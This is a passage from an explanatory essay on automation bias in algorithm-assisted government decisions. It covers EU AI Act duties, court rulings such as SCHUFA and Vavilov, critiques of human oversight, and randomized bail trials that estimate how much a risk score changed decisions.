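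The record's usefulness depends on how much effort the officer puts into it. If the software won't show the score until she enters a provisional decision, she may enter the first thing that comes to mind, or "refer for further review" on every file. The X-ray experiment showed that even a careful first judgment doesn't remove the output's effect.

### From a general risk to a particular file

An officer can learn about automation bias in a course and still be unable to tell an applicant whether the score changed his result.

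Suppose an office tests its system, finds that the score changes 10 decisions in every 100, and tells all its officers. One officer then writes on every file that the score did not change her decision, which is true 90% of the time. Another writes on every file that the score may have changed her decision, which nobody can disprove. Both have absorbed the training, but because each writes the same thing on every file, an applicant cannot learn from either statement whether the score changed the decision in his case.

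An officer could give a better estimate by considering whether the case was close. If all ten changed decisions were among the 25 closest cases, the chance that the score changed the result is 40% for a close case and zero for any other. Telling an applicant this would be honest and useful, but the figure comes from the office's test, not from the officer examining her own thinking.

She knows even less about the size of the influence. The 14-point loss in Qazi's trial is an average over doctors and cases, so one doctor may have spotted every error while another adopted all three. A doctor who had read the results before taking part would have known that flawed advice lowers scores, but not how much ChatGPT had changed her own diagnosis. As Wilson and Brekke pointed out, she would need to know that to correct for the influence. The failed warnings in the writing experiments did not give participants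 this information either.

Training could still improve reports if it taught officers to keep better evidence rather than to introspect harder. They could learn, for example, to note their first impression, the time they looked at the score, and which documents they opened because of it. The experiments on doctors, cadets and students did not test whether such training makes reports more accurate.

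### When warnings make officers discount good advice

A warned officer may also overcorrect. If she can't tell good outputs from bad ones, the simplest way to follow bad advice less often is to rely less on the system overall.

Suppose that on 100 files a system disagrees with what an officer would decide alone. The system is right on 70 of them and she is right on 30, but she can't tell which recommendations are wrong, either before or after a warning. She follows the system on 80% of these files before the warning and on 50% afterwards.

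| Result on the 100 files | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Follows wrong advice | 24 | 15 |
| Rejects right advice | 14 | 35 |
| Total mistakes | 38 | 50 |
| Decisions the system changed | 80 | 50 |

After the warning, the officer makes more mistakes in total, even though her mistakes from following the system fell by more than a third. An office that counted only over-reliance would therefore report that the warning had worked. The system still changes half of her decisions on these files, although she could sincerely describe herself as sceptical of it. The same warning would reduce her mistakes if the system were usually wrong when it disagreed with her, so an office needs to know how good its system is before it can tell whether officers trust it too much.

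Seeing a system fail may encourage this kind of discounting. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people's trust in it more than its successes did. A trainer who fills a course with the system's dramatic mistakes could leave officers wary of it even if it is normally better than they are. The trainer would also have to show them what the system gets right, and how often.

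An officer who over-corrects is also still influenced by the system. She may refuse to give a high score any weight, but read the bank statement suspiciously because the score led her to check it. The system's advice may even lead her to do the opposite. Suppose it correctly rates an applicant as low-risk. She has learned not to trust easy approvals, so she searches for a problem, finds an unexplained deposit and refuses him a visa. She would have approved him if she had not seen the rating, but the log records an independent decision against the system's advice, and she remembers resisting it.

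## Written reasons and the legal duty to state the system's role

An officer who can't tell how a score affected her decision still has to give reasons for it, and some laws also require her department to describe the system's part in the decision. Some of these rules require a justification of the decision, others require an explanation of how the model produced its output, and a few concern the system's "role", which could mean its place in the office's procedure or its influence on a particular case.

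### Europe's duty to stay aware of automation bias

Many of the requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including some in policing, migration, public benefits and the courts. Under the Act, the organisation that develops a system is its *provider*, and an organisation that uses it, such as an immigration department, is a *deployer*.

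Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and override it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also quotes a requirement that overseers be able to stay alert to the risk of trusting the output automatically or too much. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, the only cognitive bias it mentions.

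An officer could have all of these abilities and never explain anything to an applicant. Article 14 is meant to improve the decision, and it gives the applicant no right to a justification, an explanation of the model or a statement of how the system influenced the officer. It also relies on officers' awareness of bias to protect people, although warnings about bias failed to protect the participants in the writing experiments.

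In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. An inspector can check that a manual describes automation bias and that a warning appears on the screen, but it is much harder to check whether an officer had the warning in mind when she opened a particular file. A bad decision would not prove she had forgotten the warning, because people who know about the bias still follow wrong advice.

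*Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can put a warning beside a score, but it can't reduce an officer's workload. The law does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it gives them a general duty to promote AI literacy among their staff. Lawmakers weakened the literacy duty in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations must now support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

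### What a person may ask under Article 86

Article 86 comes closer to answering the refused traveller's question about influence. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, it entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, unless the system is used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

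The main elements of a decision are largely its justification, but the Act does not define the system's "role". A department might write that a tool placed the application in a high-risk group and that an officer then reviewed the file. It can take both facts from its records. If "role" includes influence, the department would also have to say whether the grouping changed the result, and perhaps no one in the department knows.

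The phrase "in the decision-making procedure" favours the narrower meaning, because it refers to how the office works rather than how one officer thinks. A recital in the Act's preamble favours the broader meaning, because it describes the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights, and a paragraph equally true of every file gives an applicant very little to contest.

The right also covers only decisions taken "on the basis of" an output. If an officer sincerely believes that she relied only on the bank statement and not on the score, her department might conclude that it doesn't owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86. But the score may have made her suspicious of the bank statement without her noticing. The applicant would then lose the right to ask about the score's role because the officer was unaware of it. A court could avoid this by treating any output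 that an officer consulted as part of the basis for her decision.

Many patients have no right under Article 86 to ask what role an AI system played in their diagnosis. The article covers only systems listed in Annex III, while AI in medical devices usually counts as high-risk under a separate list, Annex I. A patient can use Article 86 only if the system also appears in Annex III, as some emergency triage tools do.

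### When the European duties begin

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of the high-risk rules. The table takes the new dates from EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, and a transitional rule for large databases from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Systems | When Article 14 applies |
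|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as visas and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Components of certain large EU databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

"Older" here means on the market or in use before the high-risk rules began to apply. An older system meant for private deployers stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly. An immigration department that already uses a tool could have until 2030 to comply, unless someone redesigns the tool first.

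The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone its chapter, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 should apply. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave that date in a consumer manual written before the Omnibus. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems in Annex III as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

An applicant refused a visa in October 2026 could argue that the right under Article 86 already exists, because the article is in force and Annex III lists visa systems. The department could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, and that the transitional rule for older systems delays the whole Act, including Article 86. The department's argument seems stronger, at least for an older system that nobody has redesigned, but the Omnibus does not expressly address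 the point.

### A score that someone else "draws strongly" on

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation might hope to avoid this restriction by having a person sign each decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21).

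A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it her credit score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it described its method in general terms but withheld the factors' weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, borrowers would be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to say.

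This ruling makes a legal right depend on how heavily someone relied on an output. The Court did not define "draws strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. That finding is useful because it does not depend on a loan officer's memory, but it measures how often decisions agreed with the score, which can differ greatly from how much the score influenced them.

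Suppose a system in one visa office flags 100 applicants and officers refuse 95 of them. Without the flag, they would have refused 90 of those 95 and nobody else, so the flag changed 5 decisions. In a second office, officers refuse only 30 of 100 flagged applicants, but without the flag they would have refused only 10 of those 30 and nobody else, so the flag changed 20 decisions. A court that looked only at agreement would conclude that officers draw strongly on the system in the first office and not in the second, though the flag caused four times as many refusals in the second.

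In SCHUFA, the Court was concerned with a score that practically dictates a refusal, and agreement between scores and decisions is reasonable evidence of that. Agreement is less useful as evidence in an ordinary office, where a flag tips a minority of close cases. The ruling also involved a credit agency and a separate lender, so courts may have to decide how far it extends to a department that scores applications for its own officers.

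In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what people can learn about an automated decision of this kind. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might help to explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

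This is a right to a model explanation, and the Court's suggestion makes it useful. In the earlier example of two systems with identical SHAP explanations, a "what if" statement would tell a visa applicant with low funds that more money would have lowered his score to 0.33 in one system and 0.21 in the other. But he would still not know whether the score changed the officer's decision.

### Canada's notice of the system's role

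Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officers as well as those that replace them. For all but the lowest-impact systems, departments must tell people beforehand that they use automation. After a refusal, departments must describe the system's role and output and justify the decision, including the main factors that led to it.

A department can comply by listing the factors the officer wrote down, even though "led to it" sounds causal. It can also describe the system's role in the same general terms for every applicant, as it could with the triage tools.

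Canadian courts assess the justification an official gives for a decision. *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019) concerned Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to undercover Russian spies. An official had cancelled his citizenship certificate on the ground that children of foreign government employees did not qualify. The Supreme Court found this reading of the law unreasonable and set out how judges should review official decisions.

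Under Vavilov, a judge begins with the reasons the official gave and checks that the reasoning is coherent and that the facts and the law justify it. A defensible result is not enough if the official's reasons don't justify it, and the judge may not supply better reasons to uphold the decision. Officials must also explain more when a decision has severe consequences for the person affected.

A careless refusal will struggle to meet this standard. An officer who writes "insufficient funds" without mentioning the applicant's savings account may well lose in court. But a judge reviews the written reasons, read with the record. If a flag tipped an officer towards refusal, the officer could still fully meet the standard by writing a careful account of a weak bank statement.

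The Federal Court addressed this in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). An applicant refused a work permit objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that assembles application data for officers. Justice Brown answered that the court had to judge whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of artificial intelligence, and wrote that anything else would "elevate process over substance". An applicant worried about a tool's influence therefore does better to find a fault in the reasons.

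### Recommendations that need no explanation

Applicants, courts and auditors depend on what an office records, and software can require officials to record more about some decisions than others. The British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends cases for possible enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about it after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain their decision if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

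Privacy International's main concern is that these features push busy officials to accept recommendations. The features also limit what anyone can learn from the record. Suppose officials accept 900 recommendations and reject 100. Only the rejections come with written explanations, so an auditor who reads them all will find 100 examples of independent judgment. The 900 acceptances may include careful reviews, quick approvals and cases where the recommendation changed the decision, but the record contains no explanations to help tell them apart.

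The Home Office may have a sensible reason for requiring officials to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Developers can use explanations of rejections to find where a rule goes wrong, and an official who accepts a recommendation may justify the resulting action elsewhere. Requiring an explanation for every acceptance could produce hundreds of entries that read "agree with recommendation".

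*Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection and freedom of information regulator, includes the department's own account of IPIC. The department says that IPIC uses rules to suggest which case an official should deal with next, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Staff can accept or reject each recommendation, are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones, and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because someone must still enter it in the main casework system. The department checks a random sample of the data and rules each year.

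The Commissioner accepted that account in November 2024 and allowed the Home Office to keep parts of the documents secret. But the case was about access to information, so the Commissioner did not test how officials respond to the tool. Privacy International disputes that the tool is used so narrowly, citing training materials that mention bail conditions, deportations and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Commissioner had rejected an argument that the training guide showed a broader use.

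In August 2025, Privacy International filed a data protection complaint about IPIC and another tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that officials used the tagging tool for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023. The group wants the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that human review is so inadequate that some decisions may legally count as solely automated.

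The group had reported no outcome by the end of May 2026. Parliament has meanwhile rewritten the rule behind that argument. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. In Britain, as in the EU after SCHUFA, people's rights now depend partly on how much the decision relied on automated output.

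UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* summarises a report in which another campaign group, Open Rights Group, criticises secrecy about IPIC and other Home Office tools. The department replied, much as Canada's did, that AI does not replace human decisions.

### Software that structures the reasons

The Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) can affect a decision without giving a score or recommendation. Examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use it when they first assess a disability claim. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how eCAT takes them through a five-step legal test, with set screens and required fields. Their answers produce the Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official explanation and a key part of the record for later judges.

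Talbert, a data scientist, argues that the software can narrow an examiner's reasoning without this being recorded. If the law allows two ways to analyse a claim and the screens offer only one, the official explanation omits the other. A judge would see a complete set of answers and have no reason to ask about the missing analysis. In one update, the agency configured eCAT to stop examiners from inadvertently using a particular rule to decide a claim, but did not amend the regulation containing it.

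The update shows that the agency can use software to change how examiners apply the law. It doesn't show that claimants were harmed, since the agency may have been preventing a legal mistake, and Talbert doesn't compare decisions from before and after the update. His clearer example comes from US immigration detention, where officials removed "release" from a risk tool's possible recommendations. He cites a study estimating that this halved releases.

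eCAT's influence is unusually hard to define. An examiner can set aside a risk score and ask how she would have decided without it, but she can't complete a claim without eCAT's mandatory form. The useful comparison is with a form that has different questions, or the same questions in another order. If she has only used one form, she has little basis for saying how another would have changed her reasoning.

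Structured forms can stop an examiner from skipping a required step, and they make explanations easier to compare. Talbert wants agencies to disclose the main design features that restrict reasoning. Judges would then at least know which arguments the form gave an examiner no place to enter. He also wants agencies to assess whether major changes need public consultation. He doesn't propose abolishing the forms or publishing their source code.

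### The objection that law never asked for psychology

Officers have always decided under influences they can't describe. A judge may be harsher after a bad night's sleep, and a caseworker may distrust a claimant who resembles someone who once lied to her. No statute requires either of them to report such influences, and a law that did would produce little reliable information. On this view, a legal system should require officers to give good reasons and should test those reasons in public, and it shouldn't treat a computer's output as uniquely mysterious.

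Courts have often deliberately avoided asking what a decision-maker actually thought. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court disapproved of lawyers questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had decided on charges at livestock markets. American courts still generally refuse to examine an official's mental processes without a strong showing of bad faith. When someone alleges that a judge is biased, British and Canadian courts ask how the situation would look to an informed observer, so nobody has to establish what the judge actually thought.

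A justification also protects people in a way that a causal account can't. If an officer writes that an applicant lacked funds, the applicant can produce a bank statement to prove her wrong. If she writes that the score influenced her by about 10%, the applicant has nothing to check and no clear ground of appeal. A court could not tell from even a perfect report of influence whether the refusal was lawful.

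In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people often hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than they do humans. We accept a person's reasons without seeing how her brain produced them, so in their view it is unreasonable to demand every detail of how a machine works. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do justify a higher standard for algorithms.

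In another reply, Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that comparing one brain with one neural network ignores the institutions within which officials reason. Human minds may be opaque, but these institutions require officials to give public reasons, answer objections and submit to appeals. This is a good defence of legal reasons, but these requirements work less well if the officer, her supervisor and the appeal body all see the same flag from the system.

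The Canadian traveller wants to know how an outside source affected a human decision. He might ask the same if a colleague had told the officer that his case looked suspicious, so he is not asking for a higher standard for machines. Unlike the officer's mood, the system's output is something the department chose to show her and can record and remove. It is therefore fairer to expect an account of the output than of everything else that might have influenced her, though the department may be better placed than she is to give it.

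### Three replies to the objection

A justification written after a decision can seem to explain it even if the system's output caused the decision. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge later said that he had used the COMPAS score to support his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted this explanation. It allowed judges to consider such scores if other factors independently support the sentence, and required them to explain those factors.

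The judge may well have been right, because he had also mentioned the seriousness of the offences and Loomis's record. But his statement was the kind of imagined judgment tested in the trolley experiment, where people who imagined deciding without ChatGPT's advice still leaned towards it. The court's requirement ensures that the other factors could support a lawful sentence, but it cannot establish that Loomis would have received six years on those factors alone.

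Scale is another reason to treat a system's influence as a legal matter. Suppose 200 officers each decide 500 visa applications a year. If one officer distrusts anyone with a gap in employment, her suspicion affects only the applicants whose files she handles. But if the system flags employment gaps for all 200 officers, it may raise the same suspicion about every applicant with a gap among the 100,000. Reapplying won't help much, because the next officer will see the same flag.

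Reviewing one refusal at a time can miss a pattern that affects thousands, since each letter may be reasonable by itself. Such patterns can also arise without software, because people can share a prejudice and a bad training manual can spread one across an office. The sensible response is to investigate the decision system, which doesn't require officers to be better at introspection.

Courts also ask about causes more often than the objection suggests. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher partly because he had told a radio station about the school's dress code, a disclosure that was protected speech. The US Supreme Court held that the board could defend its decision by proving that it would have made the same decision without that speech. This is the traveller's counterfactual question, and courts can answer it with documents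 and comparisons as well as testimony. But they ask it because some causes are unlawful, whereas an officer can usually consider a risk score lawfully.

Article 86 and the Canadian directive also require an account of the system's role, even when its use was lawful. Lawmakers have therefore rejected the view that a justification is always enough. They have been less clear about whether "role" includes influence. An office that reads the word narrowly can fulfil its duty without learning anything about how its officers respond to the tool.

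### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that these laws depend on abilities people mostly lack. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three main approaches to human oversight.

| Approach to oversight | Documents |
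|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by automation | 20 |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 |

Rules on solely automated decisions are easy to satisfy by adding a person who approves whatever the system recommends. Green cites evidence that people are also poor judges of when to reject a system's output, although discretion is meant to let officers reject bad ones. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often rejected a system's advice to release defendants, which increased detention and in some places worsened racial disparities.

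The documents that demand meaningful involvement generally expect overseers to have the authority to disagree with the system, to understand it, and to consider all the relevant information without relying on its output. Green objects that none of these documents defines "meaningful" precisely, and that the conditions are either hard to achieve or don't reliably improve decisions. An officer with full authority to override scores may still choose the wrong scores to override.

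His second complaint is that a government can defend a faulty tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter similarly warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Under this approach, IRCC would need evidence that officers can ignore triage results before relying on an instruction to do so.

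One response is that Green's conclusion is too broad. Green himself mentions a study of child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a tool's mistakes. Since then, the Douglas County recordings have shown workers keeping to their own view, and the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did. These findings suggest that whether oversight works depends on the conditions, though they don't prove that it usually works. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that effective overseers need power to change the outcome, suitable access to information, self-control and appropriate intentions. An officer who may override a system but isn't allowed to see its rules lacks the information needed to oversee it effectively.

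Some people value human oversight for reasons besides accuracy. A claimant may want to speak to someone who can respond to unusual circumstances, and a court may need an identifiable person who is responsible for the decision. Those are good reasons to keep an official involved even if she catches few errors, but they depend on her having real control over the decision. If she nearly always follows the score, the claimant is speaking to someone who probably won't change the result.

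Green's alternative also relies on people. The officials who assess the evidence may favour a tool they have already paid for, and members of the public may lack the time or expertise to challenge them. But unlike an officer with one file, the officials can study many decisions and postpone adopting the tool until the evidence is good enough. A later applicant could infer from their approval that officers had generally used the tool well in testing. If the department then refused him, he would still need someone to find out what the tool had done in his case.

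## Measuring the influence from outside the officer's mind

An office can find out how much a tool changes its decisions, without asking its officers, by hiding the tool's output on randomly chosen files and comparing the decisions on those files with the rest. A court in Wisconsin did this for two and a half years.

### A court that hid half of its risk assessments

In Dane County, an arrested person soon appears before a judicial officer called a commissioner, who sets the terms of release before trial. These may be a signature bond, where the person signs a promise to return and pays nothing, or cash bail, where they must deposit money before being released. The county was considering the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

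In the trial that Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. They gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge therefore could not infer anything about the person from a missing printout, whereas an officer can infer something about an applicant from a missing automated approval on a Canadian visa file.

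The first results covered 1,891 cases. The judge ordered signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without a printout and 705 of the 948 cases with one. From these totals alone, the PSA appears to have had almost no influence.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) grouped the cases by what the PSA recommended, including those where the judge never saw the recommendation. The table gives the share of people who received cash bail.

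| PSA recommendation | Cash bail, PSA hidden | Cash bail, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both rows, but the two movements nearly cancelled out in the totals. Overall agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates for the separate rows are less certain. The fall in the first row could be due to chance, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the rise in the second is 1 to 16 points. The judge did not become significantly better at distinguishing people who would miss court or be arrested again from people who would not.

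The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion with all 30 months of cases. It found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, commissioners ordered signature bonds in 45% of cases with the PSA and 58% without it. New crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly. The researchers' best guess is that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people.

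Prosecutors and defence lawyers received the PSA when the commissioner did, so a commissioner who never looked at the printout could still have responded to a lawyer who quoted it. The trial measured the overall effect of providing the PSA, including any influence through the lawyers.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a related trial in Utah that did not involve lawyers. In 9,855 cases, judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, much as visa officers do. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw each defendant's PSA. The published percentages imply that when the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges ordered it about 20% of the time if they had not seen the PSA and 28% if they had.

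### How many refusals the flag caused

Researchers can use results like these to estimate how many decisions an output changed. Suppose a visa system flags some applications, and the office randomly hides half of the flags. Officers refuse 42% of flagged applicants when they can see the flag and 30% when they can't. Because the office hid the flags at random, the two groups should be alike, so officers would have refused about 30% of the first group even without the flag.

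Now take 100 applicants whose flags the officers saw. Let *a* be the number they refuse only because of the flag, *b* the number they would refuse either way, and *c* the number they approve but would have refused without the flag. Then:

a + b = 42 (refusals with the flag shown)

b + c = 30 (refusals if the flag had been hidden)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a − c = 12, or a = 12 + c. Since c can't be negative, the flag caused at least 12 of the 42 refusals, or about 29%.

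The true number could be higher, because a flag can also prevent a refusal. For example, it might prompt an officer to telephone an employer whose letter looked forged, and the employer might confirm that the letter is genuine. In the office's totals, each refusal prevented this way offsets one that a flag caused. All three columns below fit the office's results exactly.

| What happens to 100 flagged applicants | Flag saves nobody | Flag saves 5 | Flag saves 30 |
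|---|---|---|---|
| Refused only because of the flag (a) | 12 | 17 | 42 |
| Refused either way (b) | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Approved only because of the flag (c) | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Approved either way | 58 | 53 | 28 |
| Share of refusals the flag caused | 29% | 40% | 100% |

The last column is far-fetched, since it requires the flag to turn every refusal officers would have made without it into an approval, but the refusal rates alone can't rule it out. The share is exactly 29% only if the flag never turns a refusal into an approval, so an office that wants to claim that figure needs some reason besides the refusal rates to believe this never happens.

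These figures are also reliable only with enough files to keep chance differences small. With 1,000 flagged applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference runs from about 8 to 16 points. With 100 in each group, it includes zero.

The same calculation works on the real trials. Among people in Dane County with a new-crime score of 5, 55% received cash bail with the PSA and 42% without it, so the PSA caused at least 13 of every 55 cash bail decisions, or about 24%. In Utah, when the PSA recommended release without cash bail and judges ordered it, the PSA caused at least 28% of those decisions.

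None of this shows whether the flag decided a particular refused applicant's case. Even if the office knew that the first column was correct, it would know only that 12 of the 42 refused applicants were refused because of the flag, but not which ones. All 42 files record the same thing, that the officer saw a flag and refused. If the office knows nothing else that distinguishes the applicants, it can tell each of them only that there is a 29% chance that the flag decided his case.

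The office can sometimes improve on that by comparing similar files. If officers refuse every applicant who lacks a required document even when the flag is hidden, the flag caused none of those refusals. If they refuse a certain kind of applicant only when they see the flag, it caused all of those refusals. Most groups fall somewhere in between, and defining a group more narrowly leaves the office with fewer files to compare.

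The uncertainty remains even when a decision-maker openly cites the output. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence asked for a signature bond. The commissioner called it a close call and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." The trial can't show whether he needed the assessment to settle the matter or was already about to agree with the defence.

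### Habits that carry over to the hidden files

Randomly hiding the system's output on some files works best if officers judge each file separately. If an officer has learned to follow the system's patterns, her decisions will look alike whether or not she sees the output, and the trial will underestimate the system's influence on her judgment.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) raises a problem with the Dane County trial, whose early data came from one judge who handled cases both with and without the PSA. Because people like to be consistent, a judge who has the PSA in only half of her cases might ignore it when she has it, or apply its patterns when she doesn't.

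In one model, the larger the share of cases in which a judge sees a recommendation, the more likely she is to follow one she disagrees with. Suppose an officer would follow a tool's recommendations against her own judgment 40% of the time if she saw its output on half of her files, and 60% of the time if she saw it on all of them. In every 100 files, the tool recommends refusing 30 applicants she would otherwise approve. A trial that hid half of the outputs would find 12 extra refusals per 100 files with the output shown. If the office then showed every output, there would be 18 extra refusals per 100 files.

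Conversely, if officers respond less as they see more high-risk warnings, a trial that hides half of the warnings will overestimate the effect of showing them all. When Raji and Liu simulated different ways of assigning the Dane County cases, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because the simulated judges behaved as the models assumed, this is evidence of how wrong a trial's estimate could be, but it doesn't establish that the Dane County trial's estimate was wrong.

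Imai and colleagues tested whether the printouts at one day's hearings affected decisions at the next day's, and found no sign that they did. They cautioned that, given their number of cases, the test could probably detect only a large effect. Raji and Liu add that the test could not have detected a response to the overall share of cases with a printout, because it left that share unchanged.

The alternative is to randomise officers, so that some always see the output and others never do. Douglas County's trial assigned its child-protection teams this way. But officers differ in strictness, and with only a few in each group, one unusually harsh officer could produce a difference between the groups. Randomising officers also can't remove habits they formed before the trial.

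The best time for a trial is therefore before everyone starts using the tool. Dane County ended its comparison when the study period ended, and from 3 January 2020 it was to print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). If commissioners came to rely on the PSA more in later years, the county could not detect the change by comparing cases with and without it.

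### Recording a judgment before the output appears

An officer can provide part of the comparison by recording a decision before she sees the output. If the file shows that she chose to approve, then saw a flag and refused, the applicant has much better evidence of the system's influence than a percentage would provide.

It still isn't proof, because she may have noticed something new when she looked at the file again. An office can check for this by sometimes showing no output before the second decision. Suppose officers change an approval to a refusal on 3 files in 100 after seeing no output, and on 10 in 100 after seeing a flag. By the same reasoning as before, the flag caused at least 7 of those 10 changes.

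When the two decisions match, the output did not reverse the first one. But the X-ray experiment suggests that the output might have had more effect if it had been on the screen from the start, so the measurement applies to the new procedure, not the old one.

An office could discourage careless first judgments by picking some at random, after the officer has entered them, and making them final. Since she can't predict which ones will count, she has a reason to take them all seriously. Those files also provide a comparison group decided without the system's output. Officers must know about the arrangement, and the department must be willing to stand by the decisions.

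In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure that goes further by never showing the first person the AI's judgment. The person and the AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their decision stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's judgment either, breaks the tie.

Sending a file to a second officer when the system disagrees with the first has an unusual advantage for explaining a single decision. Suppose the first officer approves an application, the system classifies it as a refusal, and the second officer refuses it. If the office would otherwise have let the approval stand, the system changed the result by causing the second review. The office can tell the applicant this from its records, without asking either officer what influenced them. However, the second officer must not know why she received the file, or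 she may guess that the system objected to the approval.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure by recombining more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, it did worse than advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. None of the comparisons tested the procedure in a busy office, and the result depends on people being reasonably good at the task. In some comparisons where people could barely do better than guessing, AI advice with an explanation worked better.

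### Asking a second officer who hasn't seen the output

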